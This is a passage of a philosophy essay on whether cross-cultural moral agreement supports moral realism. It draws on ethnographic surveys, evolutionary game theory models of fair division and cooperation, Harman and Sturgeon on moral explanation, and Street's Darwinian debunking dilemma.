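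Many of the 961 favourable judgements come from the same society, and some from the same book, so they are not 961 independent pieces of evidence. The societies may not be independent of one another either, because of shared ancestry or contact. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was meant to reduce this difficulty, known as Galton's problem, and doesn't completely solve it. They made no statistical correction for it, though they recommend that later researchers do so with a larger sample.

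Their list of societies suggests how much dependence remains. Seven of the nine in the Pacific region speak Austronesian languages, the family that includes Malagasy and Hawaiian. All eleven in the Mediterranean region, which here includes Somalia and the Scottish Highlands, had adopted Christianity or Islam by the time modern ethnographers described them. Both religions condemn theft, and their agreement on this is no more independent than their agreement on the golden rule. The absence of regional differences doesn't rule out dependence, because societies that had all inherited a norm from a very old source would show none either.

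The ethnographers are not fully independent of one another either. They shared training, books and ideas about what a description of a society should contain. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion in 15 cultures, criticizes databases coded from ethnographies for systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes. In Curry and colleagues' survey, the coders could count a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as moral approval. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the ethnographers' vocabulary. That can't explain all of it, since many of the passages explicitly describe approval or shame, but nobody has measured how much the vocabulary contributes.

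How much societies agree also depends on how specifically we describe the norms. Curry and colleagues report that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and that property sometimes included other people. Respect for property in that sense includes respect for slaveholding, which few realists would want to count as a moral truth. The researchers also had the impression that societies ranked the norms differently, with some putting family before the wider group and others the group before family.

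People can rank duties differently even within one tradition. In a comment published with the survey, the philosopher David Wong cites Confucius's view that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Both men valued family loyalty, but they disagreed on how much, despite their shared tradition. If unrelated societies ranked such duties in the same order, that would be better evidence of convergence than their all having a word for theft.

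### What a larger sample or a better method could add

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies by using software to count words in the ethnographies that a dictionary links to the seven norms. They again found most of the norms in most societies and in every region, with minor variations between regions and between ways of making a living. The software's results matched the earlier hand-coding well enough for them to consider the method valid.

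This makes it less likely that the original result was an accident of which 60 societies were sampled or how three people read the paragraphs, but it does much less to show that the societies are independent. The new texts come from the same archive, so a bias common to ethnographers would affect both the program's results and the hand-coding used to check them. A sample four times as large will also usually include more neighbours and close cultural relatives. Under the formula, going from 60 to 256 societies at a constant correlation of 0.1 adds about one effective society, and it would add less if the additional societies raised the correlation.

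We can't simply calculate the real correlation from these surveys, because correlation measures how societies vary together, and the judgements scarcely vary when 961 out of 962 are favourable. The survey does record which societies each norm was found in, but many of the absences seem to reflect what ethnographers happened to write down.

Phylogenetic methods have a similar problem. If every society at the tips of the tree respects property, the simplest reconstruction is that their common ancestor did too and that no lineage lost the norm. The method then infers one origin, even if there were several. It works best for norms that some branches lack and others gained separately, so independence is hardest to establish for universal norms, the ones realists would most like to cite.

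A realist can fairly reply that later history still matters even if the norm against theft had a single origin. Languages that separated ten thousand years ago have few recognisable words in common, and customs change too. If nothing had kept the norm in place, we would expect many societies to have lost it by now. Its survival in so many separate histories is evidence that something maintains it, and in that respect the societies count as more than one case. But it might survive because people have noticed that theft is wrong, because they resent losing their things, or because groups that tolerate theft among their members break up. We can't distinguish between these explanations by sampling societies better.

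### One species

If researchers did find sixty societies with no common culture and no history of contact, agreement among them would be good evidence of cultural convergence. It would be much weaker evidence about whether another intelligent species would agree, because the societies would still share a human moral psychology. If that psychology leads people everywhere to the same mistake, a survey of human societies can't reveal it, just as surveyors can't find a flaw common to all their instruments by comparing their measurements.

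Societies are perfectly correlated in any moral views they hold because their members belong to the same species. For those views, ρ in the formula is 1, so the effective sample size is 1 whether we study sixty societies or six thousand.

How much this matters depends on how much of the content of morality is innate. Curry and colleagues, in reply to their critics, favour the view that people have several inborn adaptations for cooperation, and they predict that moral values will prove moderately heritable. Other theorists think that people inherit only a general ability to learn norms, and get all the content from their culture. If so, societies were freer to diverge, and their agreement is stronger evidence for realism. If Curry and colleagues are right, much of the agreement comes from evolutionary events that happened once, before the societies separated, and is weaker evidence.

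To show that moralities have converged between species, we would need at least two lineages that acquired notions of right and wrong separately, and at present we know of only one that has them. Curry and colleagues point out that many animals settle fights by displays of strength or recognise prior possession, and that some cooperate with those who cooperate with them. Some of these habits have very probably evolved more than once. But like the kindness of Darwin's baboon, they need not involve any notion of right and wrong, and the psychologist Paul Bloom presumes in his comment on the survey that rats and dogs have none.

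Even the behaviour doesn't always converge. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban mention the burying beetle, which kills some of its offspring and feeds them to the rest. This is one way to solve the problem of helping kin. If Darwin was right about bees, a beetle with a conscience might think that killing some of its offspring was its duty as a parent.

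## What selection alone would produce

Even if sixty societies had arrived at a norm independently, their agreement would be weak evidence for moral realism if selection made the norm likely whether or not realism is true. Evolutionary game theory helps us judge how likely selection makes it. A modeller imagines a population whose members follow different rules of behaviour, calculates how well each rule succeeds when its followers meet the others, and lets the more successful rules spread. The calculations don't depend on whether a rule is morally right. Success can mean leaving more offspring or attracting more imitators. Skyrms (2007) stresses that the models don't assume behaviour is innate, since some species may solve a problem of cooperation by genetic evolution and others by culture.

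### Repeated meetings and the choice of partners

Suppose a favour takes 1 unit from the giver and is worth 3 to the receiver. Two people who help each other gain 2 each, but either would gain more by taking help and giving none. If they will never meet again, selfish people will not help. If they are likely to meet again, they can gain by helping at the first meeting and afterwards doing whatever the other person did last time.

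Let *w* be the chance, after each meeting, that there will be another. Two people who follow this rule can each expect 2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − *w*). Someone who never helps gets 3 from a follower of the rule at the first meeting and nothing after that, so refusing to help is the better strategy only if *w* is below 1/3, the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. Above that value, reciprocity can withstand cheating.

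People can also choose their partners. A hunter who keeps too much of the meat may have nobody to hunt with next time, and a generous one may have several offers. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, the economist Binmore (2007) points out that animals that share food insure themselves against hunger, because each can eat from another's catch on a bad day. Under such conditions, killing or crippling a companion also harms the attacker, who loses a helper and may face retaliation from the victim's friends.

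### The division game

In Skyrms's best-known example, two players each demand a third, a half or two thirds of a cake without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to more than the whole cake, neither player gets anything. Otherwise both get what they demanded. The table gives the share each type of player receives.

| | Against modest | Against fair | Against greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
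| Modest (demands 1/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fair (demands 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Greedy (demands 2/3) | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

A population of fair players is stable. They get 1/2 each, while a modest newcomer would get 1/3 and a greedy one nothing.

A population that is half modest and half greedy is also stable. Modest players always get 1/3. Greedy players get 2/3 when they meet a modest player, which happens half the time, so they also average 1/3. A lone fair player would get 1/2 from modest players and nothing from greedy ones, an average of 1/4. The fair rule therefore dies out, even though everyone would be better off if everyone followed it. On average, a third of the cake goes to waste, because modest pairs leave some of it and greedy pairs get none.

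So far the players have met at random. Skyrms also considered populations in which players are more likely to meet their own type than they would be by chance, as might happen if children learn from their neighbours and then deal mostly with them. If a type makes up a share *p* of the population, its members meet each other with probability *p* + *e*(1 − *p*), and their chance of meeting any other type is multiplied by 1 − *e*. Meetings are random when *e* is 0, and players meet only their own type when *e* is 1.

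This changes the balance between modest and greedy players, because greedy players now meet each other more often and earn nothing when they do. If a share *m* of the population is modest, a greedy player meets a modest one with probability *m*(1 − *e*) and so earns 2/3 × *m*(1 − *e*) on average. Modest players still earn 1/3. The two types do equally well when *m*(1 − *e*) is 1/2, which now requires more than half of the population to be modest.

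Suppose a few fair players arrive. Each meets another fair player with probability *e* and a modest player with probability 1/2, and gets half the cake in either case. With greedy players they still get nothing. Their average is therefore:

*e*/2 + 1/4

This is more than 1/3 whenever *e* is greater than 1/6. Above that value, fair players spread through a population in which they would otherwise die out, even if no one believes that equal shares are just.

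### How often fair division evolves

The calculation shows when fair players can invade, but not how often a population would end up fair. Alexander and Skyrms estimated this by simulation in *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999), using a slightly different game in which players divide ten dimes and can demand any whole number of them. They started 100,000 populations from random mixtures of demands and paired the players at random. Demands that earned more than average became more common in the next generation, at the expense of those that earned less.

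In 62,209 populations, everyone ended up demanding five dimes. Another 27,469 settled into a mixture of players demanding four and six, and most of the rest into a mixture of three and seven. With larger or smaller units of money, between 57 and 63 per cent of starting points led to equal division.

The economist Peyton Young showed that if players occasionally make a random demand, and do so rarely enough, the population will spend nearly all its time at equal division in the very long run. But Alexander and Skyrms note that getting there might take a very long time. In a population of 10,000 stuck with demands of four and six, 1,334 of the players who demand six would have to try five at the same moment.

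They got a much stronger result by giving the players neighbours. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each played with the eight around her and then copied the most successful of them if that neighbour had done better than she had. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of trials, after about 16 generations on average. When they drew new neighbours for each player from the whole population in every generation, the figure fell to between 68 and 70 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping the same neighbours rather than from copying the most successful.

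The argument from convergence depends heavily on which model is more realistic. Suppose these percentages are the chance that selection alone would give a society a norm of equal shares, and that the chance is 0.9 if moral beliefs track truth. If ten independent societies all had the norm, this would favour truth-tracking by about 40 to 1 under the random-pairing model, but count against it by nearly 3 to 1 under the grid model. Neither figure is very reliable, because the simulations treat every starting mixture as equally likely and nobody knows how real societies started.

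### Who meets whom

D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, objected that Skyrms's result depends on which players tend to meet their own type. They confirmed that the mixture of modest and greedy players virtually disappears if this tendency, *e*, is 0.2 for everyone, but they questioned why it would be. Fair players benefit from meeting each other, whereas greedy players get nothing when they meet and would do better to avoid each other. Kinship might lead all types to meet their own, since relatives may behave alike and live close together, but Skyrms wanted his explanation to cover people who choose their strategies by reasoning as well as those who inherit them.

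When D'Arms and his co-authors let only the fair players seek each other out, with *e* still at 0.2, some populations again ended up half modest and half greedy. This is because, by Skyrms's formula, the stable mixture is half and half again if greedy players no longer meet each other unusually often. A rare fair player then meets other fair players 20 per cent of the time and modest players 40 per cent, and gets half the cake in both cases, for an average of 0.3. That is still less than 1/3, and fair players could invade only if *e* exceeded 1/3.

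Greedy players might also learn to avoid each other. In the simulations, this avoidance increased the range of starting points that led to the unfair mixture by about two thirds. Adding a penalty for being choosy about partners increased it by roughly another 13 per cent.

Alexander replied with a spatial model. On a grid, players who copy their neighbours end up surrounded by players like themselves, so the modeller doesn't have to assume that similar players tend to meet. This is a good answer for villagers who deal mainly with their neighbours, and Alexander and Skyrms suggest that early human culture may have been closer to this than to random meetings. The answer is less convincing for people who can travel to find someone easier to exploit.

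### The folk theorem

The division game has only a few stable outcomes, but people who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain many more, because each can threaten to stop cooperating. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version of this result, which is known as the folk theorem. Roughly, if two players care enough about the future, they can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the other could force on her. With more than two players, the theorem needs a further condition.

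Some of these outcomes are exploitative. For example, a peasant and a landlord might exchange the favours described earlier, where the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3. The peasant helps at every meeting and the landlord only at every second one, and both know that all help will stop for good if either breaks the pattern. The peasant then gains 0.5 per meeting on average and the landlord 2.5. The peasant would prefer an equal exchange, but he can't get one by refusing to help, because he would then get nothing. The arrangement is stable if the chance of another meeting is above about 0.77. Exploitation is therefore harder to sustain than equal exchange, which needs a chance of only 1/3, but people who spend their lives in one village would easily meet either condition.

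Binmore (2006) argues that fairness norms evolved to select one of the infinitely many efficient outcomes open to our prehuman ancestors. On this view, a group needs a way to settle on one outcome, much as a country needs a rule about which side of the road to drive on. *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006), a critique of Binmore's theory, objects that the outcomes described by the folk theorem are not dynamically stable in games with several players. A population might therefore never reach them, or might drift away after a small disturbance. The theorem describes only which outcomes people could sustain once they reached them, so we still need models like those of the division game to predict which outcomes they are likely to reach.

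Withdrawing help also works poorly as a threat in a large group, because it hurts cooperators as well as defectors. Punishing offenders individually avoids this problem, and *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) explains how a willingness to punish at a loss to oneself could evolve and sustain cooperation in larger groups than earlier models allowed. But people can punish almost anything. If a group beats anyone who eats a certain harmless food, and also anyone who refuses to join in the beating, its members do better to avoid the food and join in. Boyd and Richerson (1992) make this point in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

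### Rank and outsiders

In the division game, all players look alike. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor 2022) reviews models in which players belong to visible groups, say greens and yellows, and can treat the two groups differently. The players divide ten units by demanding three, five or seven. Within each group, equal division tends to evolve as before. Between the groups, three outcomes are stable: both demand five, yellows demand seven and greens three, or the reverse. An unequal outcome is stable because once yellows regularly demand seven, a green who demands five gets nothing.

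Unequal divisions between groups can emerge even if neither group is stronger and nobody dislikes anyone. In an early model by Robert Axtell and colleagues, two groups most often arrived at equal divisions, but regularly at unequal ones too. O'Connor concludes that we should not expect social arrangements that emerge this way to be fair, since every society distinguishes people by gender and age, and many also by race, religion, caste or class.

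Visible group membership also prevents the waste that unequal demands otherwise cause. Without it, two players who each demand seven of the ten units sometimes meet, and both get nothing. When everyone can see who is supposed to demand seven and who three, the two demands use up all ten units, just as two demands of five do. A society that discriminates in this way need not produce less than an egalitarian one, so competition between societies need not eliminate it.

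The same reasoning can explain respect for property. When two animals want the same thing, both may be injured if neither gives way. If the first to arrive always stands its ground and the latecomer always retreats, they avoid the fight. But people would avoid just as many fights if women always gave way to men. Either rule can be stable, although we admire only one. Skyrms remarks that different social contracts evolved in different circumstances and that existing ones are "not altogether admirable".

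### Which norms to expect

The models make some norms likely among creatures that recognise one another, meet often and gain by cooperating. They leave many other questions open.

| Subject | What selection makes likely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Favours | Returning help and avoiding or punishing cheats | How much one owes in return |
| Harm | Limits on killing and injuring those one depends on | Whether the limits protect people who can no longer contribute |
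| Sharing | Roughly equal shares between similar people who deal with their neighbours | Shares between people of different sex, class or strength |
| Property | Some rule about who gives way | What people may own, and who may own it |
| Rank | Nothing definite, since both equality and hierarchy can be stable | Who ranks above whom, and by how much |
| Outsiders | Restraint where people expect to deal with them again | Whether to treat other outsiders as enemies or as equals |

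Darwin's bees fit the second row because the workers kill drones that are no longer useful to the hive. Cobbe's reports of families who killed their elderly parents may fit it too.

These models fit the survey of sixty societies less closely. Curry and colleagues often found approval of returning favours, much as the models predict, but rarely found approval of dividing disputed resources, a norm that philosophers have modelled in particular detail. Even allowing for gaps in the ethnographies, the survey does not strongly support the idea that selection has made equal sharing a universal norm.

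### From behaviour to moral attitudes

A player who demands half the cake because it benefits her need not have any sense of justice. D'Arms and the philosopher Philip Kitcher have pressed this objection, which Volkov (2026) discusses in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*. Human morality includes guilt and disapproval of rule-breakers, and the early models contain neither. D'Arms added that guilt is unnecessary in those models because a greedy player's losses are enough to correct her. Volkov replies that modellers can represent morality if they treat it as a matter of emotions and define each emotion by what it does, and he offers a computer model to show that this is possible.

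Selection can also act on preferences instead of fixed demands. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* compares selfish players with players who dislike inequality. Both kinds repeatedly divide ten units by demanding 2.5, 5 or 7.5, and learn from their partners' past demands. In one version, egalitarians subtract a quarter of the difference between the two shares from the value of their own. A selfish player who is unsure whether her partner will demand 5 or 7.5 should demand 2.5 once she thinks 7.5 is more likely. The smaller share is worth less to an egalitarian, so she should demand 5 until she thinks the chance that her partner will demand 7.5 is above about 71 per cent.

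In Torsell's simulations, egalitarians tended to end up with more of the resource than selfish players, and under a wide range of assumptions they took over any population that included some of them at the start. Selection can therefore favour a dislike of unequal shares, and not only the habit of demanding half. However, disliking inequality is not the same as believing it is wrong. To explain the belief, a debunker has to add that creatures with language turn such feelings into moral judgements. This is plausible, and close to what Darwin thought, but the model does not show it.

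### What each side can use

Selection gives debunkers a mechanism that could produce some shared norms whether or not there are moral truths. It best explains returning favours and limiting harm within the group. It explains equal sharing less well, because whether that norm evolves depends on who interacts with whom. Debunkers should not assume that it explains every norm. The folk theorem implies that a great many norms could be stable, so it does not make any particular one likely. If unconnected societies all held that strangers deserve as much help as neighbours, a debunker could not explain their agreement just by showing that such a norm can be stable.

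Realists can point out that the models rest on facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. A population of modest and greedy players wastes a third of its cake, and any creature that lives by sharing faces the same problem. A naturalist realist may count some of these facts as moral facts. But when yellows always take seven units and greens always take three, no cake is wasted, so a realist who thinks this arrangement unjust needs some further fact to explain why.

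## Whether moral facts are needed to explain the agreement

In the division game, equal shares spread because of what the players earn and whom they meet. This explanation does not assume that equal shares are fair. A realist who infers moral truth from moral agreement has to show that moral facts would improve explanations of this kind. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether moral facts improve any explanation.

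### Harman's comparison

Gilbert Harman began the modern debate in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) by comparing two observations. A physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber, a box of vapour in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and thinks that a proton has passed. Someone else sees hoodlums set fire to a cat and thinks that this is wrong. Both observers rely on beliefs they already hold, the physicist on a theory of particles and the other on views about animals, pain and morality.

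An explanation of the physicist's thought has to start with the proton. As Schechter describes it in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, the proton disturbed the vapour, light from the trail reached her eye, and signals passed along her optic nerve. Light from the burning cat also reached the other observer's eye, but the rest of the explanation seems to require only her upbringing and psychology. We would explain the observer's thought in the same way whether or not burning cats is really wrong.

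Course notes from Pomona College add a scientific example and a moral one. The physicist Ernest Rutherford was astonished when some of the particles he fired at thin metal bounced backwards, and he concluded that atoms have a tiny, dense nucleus. The moral example comes from the English Civil War. A commander besieged by the Parliamentary army wrote in about 1645 that his men had tied lit matches to dogs, cats and worn-out horses and sent them towards the enemy, and he called this "recreation". Perhaps the men enjoyed the enemy's panic rather than the animals' pain, as the notes allow. But if they did feel no pity, nothing they saw in the animals changed their minds in the way that seeing the particles rebound changed Rutherford's. A realist can say that the men overlooked a moral fact, much as an untrained visitor to a laboratory might see only a streak of vapour, but she then has to explain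 how that fact affects the people who do notice it.

Schechter states the principle behind Harman's challenge roughly as follows: if we have good reason to think that the best explanation of all our evidence does not involve a certain kind of fact, we lose any justification we had for believing in such facts, unless the evidence itself includes them. The challenge does not require every belief to be caused by the fact it is about. Someone watching a pot on a stove can know that the water will boil, although the future boiling did not cause her belief.

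Some robust realists reject this principle. Enoch argues that we are also justified in believing in normative truths because we cannot deliberate without assuming that they exist. But his argument does not use convergence. Anyone who argues from convergence infers moral facts from what they would explain, so she has little ground to object when Harman asks whether moral facts do explain the agreement.

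Harman believed in moral facts of a kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism*, he thought they depend on people's own aims and suspected that philosophers could reduce them to natural facts. Such facts could explain our moral beliefs without supporting moral realism.

### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that we often, and rightly, explain events by citing moral facts. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets out his test for whether a fact matters to an explanation, which is to ask what would have happened without it. In the case of the hoodlums, this means asking whether the observer would still have thought their act was wrong if it had not been.

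Sturgeon thought she probably would not. Two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so we have to imagine a different act to imagine that the act was not wrong. In the version from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), the children might have been petting the cat. Similarly, if Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would have lacked the racism and paranoia that led him to order the extermination of the Jews.

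Moral facts do not pass this test automatically. Sturgeon conceded that an observer who hated children might have condemned them whatever they were doing, in which case the wrongness of their act would not help to explain her judgement.

Harman's supporters think the test is still too easy to pass. Suppose villagers believe that every wind above a certain speed carries a curse, and last night a strong wind knocked down a barn. If the wind had carried no curse, it would have been weaker, and the barn would still be standing. The curse passes the test, yet we don't need it to explain why the barn fell. Sturgeon could answer that we have good reason to believe in depravity and none to believe in curses. But that reason can't come from the test, which assumes from the start that the facts in question exist.

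A harder test is to imagine that the cat, the fire and the pain were exactly the same but the act was not wrong. The observer would still have judged it wrong. Sturgeon accepted this but argued that protons fail the test too. If the physicist's theories were badly mistaken and such trails did not indicate protons, she would still have thought she saw a proton.

But the two cases still differ. Without a proton, something else must have made the trail. If burning the cat weren't wrong but everything else were the same, the observer's reaction would still have all the causes it had before.

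Schechter adds that, besides giving examples in which a moral explanation sounds natural, a realist has to show that we could not explain the same events equally well without moral facts, because an explanation without them is simpler. For example, Hitler's racism, paranoia and megalomania seem to explain his orders without any mention of depravity. Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, complains that realists have relied heavily on arguing from moral explanations, but no one has shown that moral facts belong in the best explanatory picture of the world.

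### What plays the part of light

Sturgeon's test is just as easy to pass when we apply it to whole societies. If theft had not been wrong, it would presumably have been harmless, and sixty societies would not have condemned it. But the harm theft does may be enough to explain why they condemned it.

Light does much more to explain eyes than moral facts do to explain moral agreement. Octopuses and vertebrates both evolved lenses because lenses focus light, and several populations of fish that settled in dark caves have lost their eyes. We could not explain either change without mentioning light.

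Lineages do not converge on detecting something merely because it exists. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) gives the example of the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves. They are as real as visible light, but most organisms would gain nothing from sensing them and would waste energy on the equipment. A fact can explain convergence as light does only if it makes a difference to the creatures that respond to it.

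If robust realists are right that moral facts have no causal effects, those facts cannot have caused moralities to converge. A creature that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but, as Street points out, it cannot run into or fall over an irreducibly normative truth.

Facts about cooperation are a much better candidate for explaining the agreement. Reciprocity withstands cheating only if people are likely enough to meet again. If people never met twice, we would expect a norm of returning favours to disappear, as eyes did in cave fish. The herders' culture of honour fits the same pattern.

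Naturalist realists can say that these facts about cooperation are moral facts. If so, asking whether morality or cooperation explains the norms would be like asking whether water or H₂O wore away a rock. Schechter agrees that a naturalist who reduces moral facts to natural facts in this way can easily answer Harman, because the natural facts are already part of our explanations. The naturalist still has to explain why moral facts are identical with these natural facts and not others.

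### Tracking and the adaptive link

As part of her argument against realism, Street compares two explanations of why people tend to make certain evaluative judgements. On the tracking account, our ancestors did better because they grasped evaluative truths. Derek Parfit similarly suggested that selection may have favoured our ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured speed in cheetahs. On the adaptive link account, the judgements helped our ancestors because they linked circumstances to useful responses. Street compares them to the reflex that pulls a hand from a hot surface and to the mechanism that shuts a Venus flytrap on an insect. In the same way, the judgement that a favour deserves a return prompts people who have received help to help in return.

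Street thinks the adaptive link account is more parsimonious, since it does not mention independent evaluative truths, and also clearer. We know why it helps an animal to notice a predator, but a defender of the tracking account must explain why it would help to notice a moral truth, and "because it is true" does not explain it. Naturalists can answer more easily, because the moral facts they propose have effects. Street objects that they would still have to say which natural fact makes it true that parents should care for their children, and why perceiving that fact helped. The adaptive link account does not have to identify any such fact.

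Street's third point is that the adaptive link account explains in more detail which judgements people make. For example, people commonly favour their own group, and the account explains this by the fact that helping relatives or people likely to return the help tends to be adaptive. If that bias is mistaken, as many people now think, a defender of the tracking account can't explain it by saying that it is true. Street also considers judgements that hardly anyone makes, such as that plants matter more than people, or that we have reason to scream at anything purple. The adaptive link account explains why these are rare, since creatures guided by them would have gained nothing or done badly, whereas the tracking account adds only that they are false.

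As with the earlier norm about distant strangers, we may expect different patterns of group bias depending on whether moral beliefs track truth or fitness. If outsiders matter as much as insiders, a widespread tendency to favour insiders counts against the view that moral beliefs track truth, but the premise that they matter equally is itself a moral belief.

### Artiga's defence of tracking

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that Street has not refuted the tracking account. On parsimony, he points out that her argument assumes realism in order to show that it leads to trouble. Once we assume that there are moral facts, saying that our beliefs track them adds no further entities. If the complaint is that realism posits too much, it is an old one that does not depend on evolution. He says much the same about the worry that moral facts have no effects, and notes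 that some realists have already replied to it.

These are fair answers to Street, but they don't help a realist who argues from convergence. That realist is trying to establish that there are moral facts, so she can't assume them, and she must answer the old complaints.

Artiga answers Street's third point with an example about crickets. Crickets have hairs at the rear that respond to moving air. When the air moves as it does when a predator approaches, a neuron fires and the cricket flees the other way. Selection kept this mechanism because the neuron fired often enough when there was a predator, and because the cricket then ran away. An accurate signal would have been useless to a cricket that could not move. Artiga concludes that tracking the truth and prompting useful behaviour are parts of one explanation, not rivals. Street is therefore wrong to reject tracking on the ground that truth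 alone explains so little, since truth alone would not explain the cricket's neuron either.

He also describes the philosopher Fred Dretske's model, in which truth plays no part in the original selection. An internal state happens to occur when some condition holds, and happens to trigger a helpful movement. The state comes to represent the condition only after selection preserves this arrangement. So a belief might come to track something even though selection favoured it only for its effects on behaviour.

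Artiga shows that tracking and the adaptive link are compatible, but he doesn't claim to show that moral beliefs do track moral facts. In his example, running away helps the cricket because there is a predator. Returning a favour helps because the other person is likely to help again, which is a fact about cooperation. For a moral fact to play the predator's role, the benefit of the behaviour would have to depend on that fact. A naturalist can accept this dependence, but a robust realist can't. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, holds that genes and culture evolving together could have tracked mind-independent moral truth but probably did not.

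### Whether one account should cover all beliefs

Realists can also appeal to a different kind of simplicity. Brandon Long, in *Scientific Unity in Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, observes that some antirealists give two accounts of how selection shaped our attitudes. They say that it led us to track truths about what we have reason to believe (for example, that we should trust good evidence), but they explain moral attitudes by adaptive links. A realist can say that selection led us to track truths in both cases. This theory posits more facts but fewer kinds of explanation, and Long notes that philosophers have not agreed on how to weigh these two kinds of simplicity against each other.

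A unified explanation is better only if the things it explains are alike in the relevant way. Eyes detect light, but biologists do not describe wings as detecting air just to give both the same explanation. Much of the disagreement between realists and antirealists is about whether moral beliefs are enough like beliefs about evidence to share an explanation.

Long concedes that an antirealist who explains all these attitudes by adaptive links has the simplest theory. But she must then say that even our respect for evidence spread because it was useful, whether or not there are independent truths about what we ought to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers find it hard to deny such truths, so realists regard it as a victory if their opponents have to deny them.

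### Injustice as a cause

Moral explanations might still be useful at a more general level. Historians sometimes say that the injustice of slavery contributed to its end, an example given in *Moral Explanations*. But each particular emancipation also has a more detailed explanation in terms of revolts, prices, laws and votes, so it remains to be explained what injustice could add.

In other subjects, higher-level explanations can add information to lower-level ones. A square peg an inch wide will not go through a round hole an inch wide. The positions of the atoms in the peg explain this completely, but from the shapes we can also tell that a peg of brass or oak would have stuck. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call an explanation like the one by shape a program explanation. Similarly, light explains what the octopus and vertebrate lineages have in common despite the different anatomy of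 their eyes.

Suppose that slaves revolt on an island, serfs in one country run away to the towns, and labourers in another refuse to work. The explanation that the arrangement was unjust might identify what the three cases share. It might also imply that the serfs would have resisted in some other way if the landowners had blocked the roads to the towns.

Field (2010) raises a difficulty for philosophers who defend moral explanations like this. Someone who knew all the lower-level facts and processes would already know the circumstances that determine what would have happened otherwise, so she would not need the moral explanation. But she would not need to mention the shape of the peg either. Artiga, following Shafer-Landau, similarly argues that if lower-level causes left moral properties with no causal role, they would probably leave mental and biological properties without one too.

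A more serious difficulty is that the higher-level explanation need not be moral. "The arrangement badly harmed people who were able to resist it" explains the revolt, the flight and the strike equally well. To show that injustice adds something to the explanation, a realist needs cases that fit only one of the two descriptions. One would be cruelty to animals, an unjust practice whose victims could not resist. If such practices also tended to collapse, and other causes did not explain why, that would be some evidence that injustice itself is a cause. The models of greens and yellows, however, suggest that unequal arrangements can be stable.

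"Because it was unjust" can also mean "because people believed it was unjust". Abolitionists' beliefs affected what they did, but an antirealist can accept that. The realist has to show that the injustice itself helped cause either the beliefs or the collapse.

### What convergence can support

If moral facts cause nothing, they cannot have caused societies to agree, so the agreement is not evidence for them in the way that a vapour trail is evidence for the proton that caused it. A robust realist may still have other grounds for her view, such as Enoch's argument from deliberation, or may find some indirect connection between moral facts and moral beliefs.

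If moral facts are facts about cooperation, they may well have helped to cause the agreement. But an antirealist can accept the same causes and deny only that they are moral facts. Both sides would then give the agreement the same probability, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the agreement would favor neither view. Any support for naturalist realism would have to come from what people use moral words for. If unrelated societies called norms right when those norms sustained cooperation, and stopped calling them right when conditions changed and they no longer sustained it, this would be some evidence that "right" refers to a property having to do with cooperation.

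Street would say that this evidence still doesn't establish realism. On her definition, a naturalist is a realist only if the identity between moral and natural facts would hold whatever our attitudes were. If another community used its moral words for quite different natural facts, a realist would have to say that at least one community was mistaken, not just that the two meant different things. Studying how people use the word "right" can't establish that, since Darwin's bees could study their own usage and find that "duty" referred to whatever kept the hive going, including the killing of brothers.

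## Whether moral beliefs are undermined if selection explains them

A realist who gives up the argument from convergence loses one reason to think there are moral truths, but she may still have others. Debunkers argue that she is worse off, because once we learn why we have our moral beliefs, we can no longer justify holding them, at least if moral truth is what realists say it is. Widespread agreement would then be a problem for realists, because it suggests that selection produced the beliefs.

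### Street's dilemma

The best-known debunking argument is Street's dilemma, published in 2006. Its first premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what we value. On her account, our ancestors inherited unreflective inclinations to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than full beliefs such as "one ought to help those who help you". A bird may feel a pull to feed its young, and a chimpanzee may feel that a favour calls for one in return. Much later, people with language turned many of these inclinations into judgements. They rejected others, but Street argues that very different inclinations would have led to very different judgements. If we had evolved like lions, for example, males would often feel that they ought to kill other males' offspring, and the mothers would not hold it against them.

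Part of Street's evidence is the same agreement that realists cite. People in many times and cultures think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that good treatment deserves good treatment in return. Street asks us to imagine that people everywhere punished altruism and rewarded anyone who deliberately harmed them. People who made those judgements would have left fewer descendants, so the prevalence of such judgements would be powerful evidence that selection had little influence on our values.

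Street's dilemma concerns how selection's influence on our values relates to moral truth. If realists say that selection favoured true beliefs, they rely on the tracking account, which Street considers worse science than the adaptive link account. If they deny any relation, selection has pushed our values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck.

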